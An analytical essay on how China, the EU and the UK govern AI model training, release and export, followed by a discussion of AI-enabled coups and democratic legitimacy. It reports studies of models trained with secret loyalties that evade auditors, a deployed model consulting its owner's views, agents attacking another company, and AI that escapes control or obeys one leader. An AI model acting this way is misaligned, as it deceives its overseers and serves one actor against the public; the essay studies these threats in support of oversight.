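China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, like the United States, have no law requiring developers to get permission before training a model. Their existing rules apply mainly when a model is released to the public, leaves the country or changes owner. The systems differ more in who makes those decisions, who can overrule them and whether officials must publish them.

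### China's published rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which chatbots the Chinese public can use. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. Officially this is a filing, but the company cannot launch the service unless the CAC accepts it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists a licensing regime among the burdens on Chinese developers. The CAC publishes the names of registered services, but not the filings it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them.

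The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a new model and use it to develop the next one without registering either.

Export rules come from other ministries. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) traces the catalogue to the Foreign Trade Law and a set of regulations on technology trade. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that met any one of three tests:

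- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights, also called parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The first two tests are easy to apply. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had met the first by 20 October, and the largest runs had used about a fifth of the computing threshold. Four models had met the second. The third test gives officials much more discretion, because the draft names no ranking body and a top-ten place on a single measure, such as number of uses, could be enough.

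The ministries took comments until 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. But the ministries imposed one duty on the day of the announcement, without consultation. Until the new catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can extend the duty to other cases by notice. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses that registration is not a licence and does not mean a technology is already on the restricted list.

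*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a 22 October report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The report came from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The proposed controls exempt technology that a company has already made public. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies an incentive to release large models before the rules become final.

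The commerce ministry also said that foreigners may use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface without triggering the controls, but that installing it on servers abroad counts as an export. Lutnick took the opposite view in June, treating a foreigner's access to Fable 5 as needing a licence.

Under the draft, a developer that kept its work in China could train a model of any size. The draft would affect training only where the technology crosses the border, for example if a company trained a model in a data centre abroad or with a foreign partner. The ministry has said that even then, automatic authorization may be available for joint research and for overseas data centres that Chinese companies run themselves.

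A company that objects to a ministry's decision can ask the ministry to reconsider, and then go to court or ask the State Council, China's cabinet, for a final ruling. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a company has little chance of overturning a decision that officials describe as a matter of national security. Under the Foreign Investment Law, the result of a national-security review is final and cannot be appealed. According to ChinaTalk, such a review reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore.

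### State shares, travel and party direction in China

Besides regulating models, the Chinese state influences AI companies through shareholdings. A fund linked to the CAC has held 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021 and chooses one of its three directors. ByteDance has said the stake was required for a news licence. Funds owned by several Chinese cities have also invested in the developer Z.ai. The public can see these holdings but not what the state's representatives say about research plans.

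The limits on researchers' travel are known only from press reports that rely on unnamed sources. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report that leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Previously, some only had to report their plans. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that officials had extended the rule to the spouses and children of some executives. These restrictions keep Chinese researchers from leaving with what they know, whereas American export law can keep foreign researchers away from a model. The restrictions make it riskier for a researcher to fall out with the authorities,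 though they do not stop a training run.

In July 2026 The Straits Times published a Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, which cited unnamed sources on private meetings between commerce officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* adds that the talks covered unreleased models, and that officials discussed making the theft of AI technology an offence under national-security law. The October draft partly confirmed the report, though it exempted online access.

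Evidence that the party directs laboratories is weaker. The party's constitution requires a branch in any organization with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to support the branch's activities. Neither text gives a branch in a private company a vote on research. The closest reported case of state influence on training is a Financial Times account from August 2025, which said officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The company reportedly went back to Nvidia for training because of technical problems. There appears to be no public record of officials refusing a training run, and they have not merged the laboratories into the kind of single project that some Americans want in order to compete with China.

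### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. The act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission can first require a company to supply documents. If these are not enough, it can test the model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the Commission can demand corrective steps. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, these can include restricting a model's availability in the EU, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

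Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the act presumes a systemic risk. The Commission may therefore hear about a training run before it ends, but it cannot refuse it.

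It is less clear whether a finished but unreleased model counts as being on the market when a company uses it to train its successor. According to a recital, part of the act's explanatory introduction, a model is not on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A company could argue that automated research fits this description. The Commission could answer that the successor is itself a product and that the research is essential to it. No court has decided the question.

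The AI Office took the first formal step in late August, when it sent requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about safety, security and independent testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request does not establish that a company has broken the law.

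On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

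A company can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision. The General Court hears the case first, and the decision stays in force unless the judges suspend it. For fines, the act gives the court unlimited jurisdiction, so it can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Judges are usually more cautious about replacing the Commission's technical judgement, such as whether a model poses a systemic risk. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would limit companies' access to evidence by letting them see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

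The Commission must give a company the reasons for its decision, but the EU treaties do not require it to publish a decision addressed to a single company. The 27 commissioners make formal decisions together, although they can delegate some to a single member. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission.

### The United Kingdom

British ministers have no general power over frontier models. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but by mid-November 2026 the country had no dedicated AI act. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several bills from individual members of Parliament. Such bills seldom become law without government support. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, relies on the companies' cooperation.

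Three older laws give UK ministers some power over AI companies. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or undo the sale of a company, or of its algorithms, if the sale threatens national security. They must publish a notice of a final order but can leave out sensitive details, and a company can challenge the order in court. The power applies only when control changes, so it does not cover a company's own research.

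The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers give secret orders to telecommunications operators, with a judge's approval. In 2025 the press revealed such an order requiring Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users. A company that runs an online chatbot might count as an operator, though the act mainly covers access to communications and would be an awkward basis for stopping a training run.

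The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes furthest. In an emergency that threatens serious harm, the government can make regulations that prohibit activities or confiscate property. It could probably use them to close a data centre where agents were out of control. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. Courts can strike them down. The government did not use these powers even during the pandemic.

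The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses and several parties, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator in September 2026. In the announcement of its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complained that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that the new regulator could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, but they doubt that one body could understand every industry that uses AI.

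The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to prohibit certain activities, including the development of very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The details would follow a public consultation. The committee also wants the new oversight body to be independent. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

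### Does the technology concentrate power?

The table sets these arrangements beside the American ones.

| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a training run? | Nobody under an AI statute; the president might try emergency powers | Nobody under a published rule; officials could apply informal pressure | Nobody under the AI Act | Ministers, in an emergency |
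| Who can stop a release? | Commerce secretary, by restricting foreign access | CAC at home; commerce ministry for exports once the draft takes effect | Commission | Ministers, in an emergency |
| Main legal text | Export Control Reform Act | 2023 interim measures; export catalogue | AI Act | Civil Contingencies Act |
| Who can overrule it? | Courts, on limited grounds; Congress, by a new law | Senior officials; courts in theory | EU courts | Parliament and courts |
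| Must officials publish it? | Not an is-informed letter | Not a refusal by the CAC | Not a decision addressed to one company | Yes, for emergency regulations |

Some of this concentration of power seems to follow from the technology. In every system, an executive body makes the first decision because it has the technical staff and can act quickly. The two governments that bargained most directly with individual developers in 2026 also had the most advanced developers in their own countries. The Commission and British ministers deal mostly with American companies, and neither has a budget close to the Pentagon's to use as leverage. Their restraint may therefore reflect a lack of means as well as better rules. The Commission's powers are also only four months old.

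But governments can use different procedures to control the same technology. Chinese officials imposed registration overnight, but they published numerical thresholds and invited comments before finalizing their export list. Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic without published criteria or consultation. The Commission normally has to hear from a company before it restricts a model, and it must state its reasons.

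Constitutional structure only partly explains how much power an executive has over AI. A British government with a majority can change the law much faster than an American president can, but British ministers ordinarily have less power over the release of a model than the US commerce secretary, because Parliament has not given it to them. Parliament can grant such powers quickly. In April 2025 it met on a Saturday and, within a day, let ministers direct the steelworks at Scunthorpe and take control if the owner disobeyed. President Truman tried to take over steel mills without such a law and lost in the Supreme Court.

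The constitution matters more once a company challenges the government. Anthropic sued the government twice, won one case and continued to sell its models throughout. Meta and Manus had no right of appeal against a Chinese security review. The four systems differ in too many ways to fully separate the effects of constitutions from those of ordinary legislation, but the American executive's formal powers over AI depend heavily on choices Congress made. The laws behind the main orders against Anthropic date from 2018 or earlier, before anyone had trained a model like Fable 5. Congress could have delegated less power under the same constitution, although the president could still have made informal requests such as the one to OpenAI.

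## How control over successor systems could be used to keep power

In 2026 officials justified their interventions in the AI industry on grounds of national security. A president could use the same tools to stay in office. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how advanced AI might help, arguing that a very small group, or even one person, could use it to seize a state, including an established democracy. Besides military takeovers, the paper considers "executive coups", in which a head of state removes the checks on his own power, much as in a self-coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think it most plausible that someone first seeks a moderate amount of power and later finds a chance to take much more.

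Rulers depend on soldiers and civil servants, any of whom can refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues argue that if AI could do these jobs, a leader would no longer have to win those people over. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and they stress that systems in 2025 were nowhere near this.

By one estimate, the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain by 2030. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Since AI does not sleep, the low estimate equals about five million human workers, a quarter of the world's research workforce. The high estimate is 2,500 times that workforce. One project could therefore outwork the whole world only if the number of copies were well above the low estimate, though five million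 workers could still outnumber the researchers in a single field such as weapons design.

### Workers who obey one leader

Davidson and colleagues call an AI workforce "singularly loyal" if it follows one person or a small group. They do not expect this by default, because the public and the courts will press for systems that obey the law. But they describe how it could happen without anyone announcing a plan to seize power. An AI company might replace its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. An army in a hurry might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict.

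Writing a rule for which orders an AI system should refuse as illegal is hard. When a court and a president disagree about whether an order is legal, a human official can consult a lawyer, stall or resign, and different officials will make different choices. Developers have to decide much of an AI system's response during training, and that decision then applies to every copy.

Authority to approve successor systems would let an official influence whose interpretation of the law they follow. He could make approval depend on the successor treating the executive's own legal advice as final, which would avoid the scandal of demanding personal loyalty. The "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon demanded in 2026 does not go that far, but it leaves the department's lawyers to make the first judgement of what is lawful. A developer that rejected the Pentagon's terms lost a customer. Rejecting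 the terms of an approval would be more serious, because the developer would lose its next model.

### Loyalties that nobody has disclosed

According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI project is most likely to create one. The head would tell obedient AI workers to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would then design its successors to have the same loyalty, and eventually models descended from it would run military equipment. Automated research makes this easier because fewer people read the code.

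In one scenario, the US government merges frontier development into a single project under a scientist named Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House. The president has formal authority over the project but still loses his office to Reeves. Centralizing AI development may therefore give a president less control than he expects.

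*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on how companies use unreleased models, also places the danger inside a company. In its scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. Both accounts are hypothetical, and both are arguments for outside scrutiny of the company's decisions.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, reports that people can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss when they can only question the model. It also describes a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches what users found in xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, when the model searched for Elon Musk's opinions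 before giving its own. xAI said the model had concluded on its own that it should align with its maker. If so, the behaviour falls outside Forethought's definition of secret loyalty, which requires intent, but it shows that a widely used product can favour one person's views without its developer intending it.

Access to the training data greatly helps auditors. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. An honest approval authority could be a strong defence, because it could refuse to approve any run until independent auditors had seen the data and code.

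A dishonest authority could misuse its power to approve successor systems. It could assign the audit to its own staff, classify the findings and approve a model it knew was compromised. It could also demand the weights and training code for a security review, which would give it what it needed to alter the model. But officials would need expert help to do this undetected, and each helper might expose the plan.

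### Getting the best system first

The last of the three dangers is exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs, faster progress by the leading developer and government-led mergers to reduce the number of frontier projects. They also expect fewer people within each project to have full use of the best models. Staff already use models months before the public does, sometimes in versions that don't refuse any requests. Once AI does most of the research, the company has less reason to give human researchers that access. A head of state could demand personal access on grounds of national security.

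They illustrate the result with an executive coup. A head of state puts all frontier development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party uses them to win landslide elections. He monitors the population, brings selective lawsuits against opponents and secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blaming a foreign power so that he can invoke emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. He could take the early steps while appearing to be a successful politician, because neither winning elections by a wide margin nor suing people is a crime.

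Approval authority includes deciding who receives a successor first. In 2026 officials approved customers for GPT-5.6 one at a time, though nobody has shown that they did so for partisan reasons. A president could use a similar rule to give his own staff a new model several months before Congress, the courts or his opponents had anything comparable. His lawyers could then search for gaps in election law with a much better tool than opposing lawyers had.

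Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse. A leader could ask his private AI adviser which military systems would probably obey an unlawful order, instead of asking a general who might report him.

Hadshar, one of the three researchers, later put more weight on gradual change. In an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she warned that power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody deliberately seized it. She wants several branches of government to have the best AI systems. Because this remedy applies whether or not a leader has bad intentions, it is easier to propose than one that accuses him of planning a coup.

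### A rival held back

An approval authority can also create a lead by delaying one developer and not another. In a simple model where a measure of capability starts at *M* and doubles every *d* months, the favoured developer reaches *M* × 2^(*T*/*d*) after *T* months. A rival that officials delay by *t* months has reached *M* × 2^((*T* − *t*)/*d*) by then. The favoured developer's capability is therefore 2^(*t*/*d*) times its rival's, whatever the starting level or the date.

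METR's time horizon is one such measure. It is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

| Delay to the rival | Gap if capability doubles every 4 months | Gap if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
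| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

At the faster doubling rate, a year's delay would leave the rival's model limited to tasks that take a person five hours by the time the favoured developer's model could handle tasks that take a 40-hour week.

A given delay produces the same gap as long as the doubling time stays constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth speeds up, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone is on the same path. If the doubling time fell to two months, a six-month delay would leave a rival 8 times behind instead of 2.8. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years of progress at recent rates in four months. Three years contain nine four-month doublings, so a rival that stood still for those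 four months would end up 512 times behind on this measure. That figure depends on a speculative estimate about a stage that no developer has reached.

None of these figures measures political power. METR's tasks are mostly technical, and a model that completes tasks eight times as long does not give its owner a matching increase in votes or soldiers. The model might help a leader plan, but officials, judges and voters would still decide for themselves how to respond.

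The formula also assumes that a refused developer stops completely. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, it moved chips to other models. A rival could similarly keep running experiments while it waited for permission, and might need less time to catch up once the delay ended.

Openly available models also limit a leader's advantage. Developers who publish their models' weights have recently trailed the frontier by only months, so a president's opponents would still have capable models. In June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed officials about Fable 5. The gap would last longer for abilities that developers refuse to release at all, such as advanced hacking.

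Approval may slow the favoured run as well, because testing, security clearances and arguments over conditions take time, so *t* in the formula is the difference between the two delays. If officials made the favoured developer wait three months and its rival nine, *t* would be six months. An authority that delayed everyone equally would create no gap between domestic developers, although foreign developers would gain.

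### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

Few coups have needed many active supporters. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. About 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The plotters depended on everybody else to stand aside. Coups often succeed because they look certain to succeed, and officers who might have resisted expect that they would be alone.

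A person can obstruct a seizure of power by refusing to take part or by opposing it. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still showed the public that something was wrong, and Nixon resigned the following August.

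Davidson made a broader version of the point to Wiblin, another podcast host. Countries have had to keep their citizens healthy and empowered to compete in the modern economy, and he expects AI to end that need. The 2025 report compares this to oil states, whose governments can live on oil revenue and so have less reason to answer to taxpayers. This is a plausible long-term concern, but it depends on an economy that runs largely without human labour, and refusals by particular people matter much sooner than that.

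### Seoul, 3 December 2024

At about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. A decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. But the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so Yoon's opponents needed to gather 151 members in one room to vote.

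Police blocked the gates, and many members climbed over the fence, including the speaker. Helicopters carrying special forces landed at about 11:50 p.m. Soldiers broke windows to enter the building while the Assembly's staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the troops. Outside, a crowd stood in the way of military vehicles. At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and none voted against. The soldiers soon began to leave, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon agreed to end martial law.

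Several people in the chain of command later described what they had declined to do:

- The general in charge of the special forces testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. He did not carry out the order, which Yoon denies giving.
- A colonel in the unit that defends the capital testified that he received a similar order and told the troops coming to reinforce him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.
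- Officers who control the airspace over Seoul held up the helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell them the purpose of the flights.
- A deputy head of the intelligence service testified that officers asked him to help track down a list of politicians, and that he did not.

Some of the soldiers' restraint probably came from confusion and poor planning, since many units learned of the operation only that evening. Even so, if the helicopters had landed 40 minutes earlier, the soldiers might have secured the chamber before enough members arrived.

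The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to end martial law to the resistance of citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader whom Yoon had defeated in 2022, won the election in June. In February 2026 a trial court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

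Among those who refused that night, the people at desks would be the easiest to replace with AI. Present-day systems can largely do the work of finding a dozen politicians from phone signals and street cameras, and a program would run the search regardless of why it was requested. Software that cleared every flight with a valid military code would have let the helicopters through without delay. An agency could install either system for efficiency, and few outsiders would see it as a loss of protection.

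The soldiers would be harder to replace. No army has robots that could enter a building, tell members of parliament from staff and carry the members out. Armed drones could have kept the members away from the building, but only by threatening or killing people, which might have turned more of the army against Yoon.

AI could not cast the members' votes or stand in for the crowd, so a leader would have to stop them from acting, for example by using AI to spread false reports that the vote had failed or to block the live video that brought people to the Assembly. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar method, in which plotters hack military communications to make a coup look finished before it is.

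In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to give up two limits. Its ban on mass surveillance of Americans would make Claude a poor substitute for the intelligence officer, and its ban on weapons that kill without human control would make it a poor substitute for the soldiers. If officials could withhold approval of a successor until its developer dropped these limits, they could remove both protections from that model at once. In Seoul, Yoon would have had to persuade each of these people separately.

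### The case against worrying yet

The most direct objection is that AI systems do not hold these jobs and governments adopt technology slowly. Anthropic's facility clearance alone took well over a year. AI is also still too unreliable for a plot that allows only one attempt, since OpenAI's agents often need a person to step in.

Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition will push armies to automate quickly, and that automating a few battalions might be enough for a coup. Past coups by small forces support the second claim only if the other battalions don't intervene, and in an army that is still mostly human, they might.

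A leader would also have to trust the AI. Davidson and colleagues accept that a plotter might unknowingly rely on systems that have their own goals and could help him seize power, then take it from him. A cautious leader might see this as a reason to keep human supporters.

Rivalry inside the government is another obstacle for a president who wants exclusive use of a successor model, because several departments would want it too. In 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to exclude its developer. The Super Intelligence Force could make this obstacle easier to overcome by giving the president one place to settle such disputes.

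Sceptics can point above all to the election of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress from the Republicans. They flipped seven Senate seats, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). They also won at least three House districts in Florida that the state's Republican legislature had redrawn to keep them out. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results (International Business Times, *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

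This is good evidence that the president's party had not entrenched itself. Redrawing districts is a classic method of entrenchment, and it failed in those Florida seats. Voters also seem able to punish a government over AI, since Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

The election result is weaker evidence about the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. Nobody has reported that the administration had exclusive use of a frontier model for its campaign or approval authority over training, so the election did not test whether either would have worked. The presidency was also not at stake. The 2028 election will be a harder test because the executive branch will change hands.

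The midterms also left most of the executive's tools in place. From January, Democrats can hold investigations in both chambers, and NPR expects Trump's judicial nominations to stall in the Senate. But Trump can veto their bills. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on the current count Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The commerce secretary can still send an is-informed letter without Congress's approval. Trump also kept his informal influence. After the election, he successfully pressured Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang.

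### Signs that the danger was rising

Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent groups audit models, that more than one company supply military AI, and that both parties in the legislature know what the best systems can do. They also recommend rules against using government AI for partisan purposes, and they support requiring approval for dangerous developments if several actors share the decision. A government that acted against several of these recommendations would be cause for concern.

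| Sign | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials delay one developer's training run while a similar run by a friendlier company goes ahead | No reported case, though officials treated the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 differently |
| Approval of a run depends on whom the model will obey, or on dropping limits on domestic surveillance | The Pentagon made such demands in contracts; no reported case for a training run |
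| A president's staff use a successor for months before Congress or the courts have anything similar | Officials chose early customers for GPT-5.6; no report of exclusive use by the White House |
| Officials pick the auditors or keep their findings from Congress | Companies choose their own auditors under the White House accord |
| AI replaces people who can now question an order, such as election officials or surveillance analysts | Little public information |
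| A government ignores a court ruling on AI or refuses to seat elected opponents | The new Congress takes office in January |

Most of these signs could have an innocent explanation. One developer's run may be more dangerous than another's, and an agency may automate surveillance work because it is short of analysts. Comparing the lengths of delays would help outsiders tell innocent cases from suspicious ones, since a three-month safety review for one company and a year-long review for its rival need more explanation than two reviews of similar length.

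Removing an existing safeguard would be more revealing than never having built one. Many safeguards are missing because nobody has built them yet, but a government that abolishes a working audit has to give a reason, and it has few good ones if the audit is cheap. An administration that expects to lose power some day also has a motive to keep such safeguards, because its opponents will inherit any loyal AI system it leaves behind. If officials stopped worrying about what the next president could do with these systems, they might no longer expect to hand them over.

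## Democratic legitimacy of governments and of private firms

A decision can turn out well even if the person who made it had no right to decide for everyone else. A president, for example, might have no right to control which AI systems may train their successors, even if he never abused that control. Company executives and boards currently make these decisions and officials have begun to influence them, but no legislature has approved either arrangement.

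### Five tests of a right to decide

Philosophers use "legitimacy" and "authority" in several ways. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* summarizes David Estlund's definitions. A state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. It has authority if its commands create moral duties. On these definitions, officials could enforce a legitimate refusal to approve a training run, and a developer would have a duty to obey an authoritative refusal even if it thought the officials were wrong.

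Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, applies simpler definitions to AI. He holds that people exercise power legitimately when they keep to the limits on it, and have authority when they have the right to exercise it. He defines power as shaping other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they cannot do the same in return. A company that trains a much stronger AI system has this kind of power even over people who never use its products.

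Lazar's argument supplies five tests for anyone who approves successor training:

- **Authorization:** the people who live with the decisions have given someone the right to make them, usually through elections and laws.
- **Accountability:** the decision-maker must answer to others who can impose consequences, including removal from office.
- **Published reasons:** a reasonably competent citizen can find out who decided, under which rules and why.
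- **Contestability:** people whom a decision harms can see the evidence for it and argue against it.
- **Reversibility:** the public can withdraw the right to decide and change what the decision-maker has done.

Lazar thinks that secret authorization fails. He imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of them. None of them can prove that they hold the office, and nobody has a reason to obey them. A developer that receives a private request from the White House has a similar problem. It may not know whether the president made the request, what power he could use if the company refused, or whether the request still applies a month later.

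Lazar accepts that some information must stay secret. He says armed forces owe an explanation to the public's representatives, in a secure setting, and not to the enemy. But the explanation must be one the audience can understand. By this standard, a senator who hears about a classified run but may not consult an expert has received very little explanation. Jay Rockefeller was in this position when he heard about surveillance in 2003.

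Other philosophers hold that whoever would decide best has the right to decide. Lazar answers that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. He concedes that a patient would sensibly choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain. But medical trials measure how well a treatment works, and patients and doctors want the same result. Nobody can run a trial on a model that does not exist yet, and a developer's owners profit when the company trains a better model.

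Lazar also allows an exception when properly authorized people are about to do something terrible. A developer might rely on this exception to refuse a lawful order to train a system that the developer expected to escape human control. The exception is easy to abuse, because anyone who defies a government can claim to be preventing a catastrophe.

### Whether AI needs democratic control

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) restate his argument in *Beyond Participatory AI*, participation takes money and time and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a system of cooperation could provide one, but Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these. In his view, AI coerces people only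 in areas such as the courts, where the state already did, and its pervasive effects come from the society that uses it.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, and they regard this as coercion in a broader sense. They also argue that nobody can separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, because its developers build values into it. Their point about opting out is too broad, since it also applies to banks and electricity, which people can't easily opt out of, and few people want to vote on how engineers design a power station.

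However, Himmelreich's conditions fit successor training better than they fit most of the software he had in mind. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear any risk from OpenAI's research when OpenAI's agents attacked it. If a developer lost control of a much stronger system, the harm could reach people who had never heard of the developer, and their social institutions would not be the main cause. His paper predates the developments of 2026, so it does not address this case.

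His conclusion is still useful. He would improve the democratic quality of administrative and executive decisions instead of asking the whole public to take part in more of them. A referendum on every training run would be too slow, but the public's representatives could write the rules under which officials approve runs. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, are more optimistic about democratization and regard eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions.

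Maas and Moreno Inglés do not want everyone involved either. They favour participation by representative groups, but only if those groups have real power. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation. On its lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate citizens; on the middle rungs, they consult citizens but can ignore the answers; and on the highest rungs, citizens share the final decision or make it themselves. A developer that surveyed the public about its next model and trained it regardless of the answers would be somewhere in the middle. Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that people who take part in AI design often cannot choose to stop the system's development, which is the choice that matters most in approving a successor.

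### The case for the state

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI's development should arguably be under democratic control because AI affects everyone. Belfield likewise thinks that the changes AI brings may be profound enough to require democratic consent, and that a private project has a serious legitimacy problem once its decisions could affect humanity as a whole.

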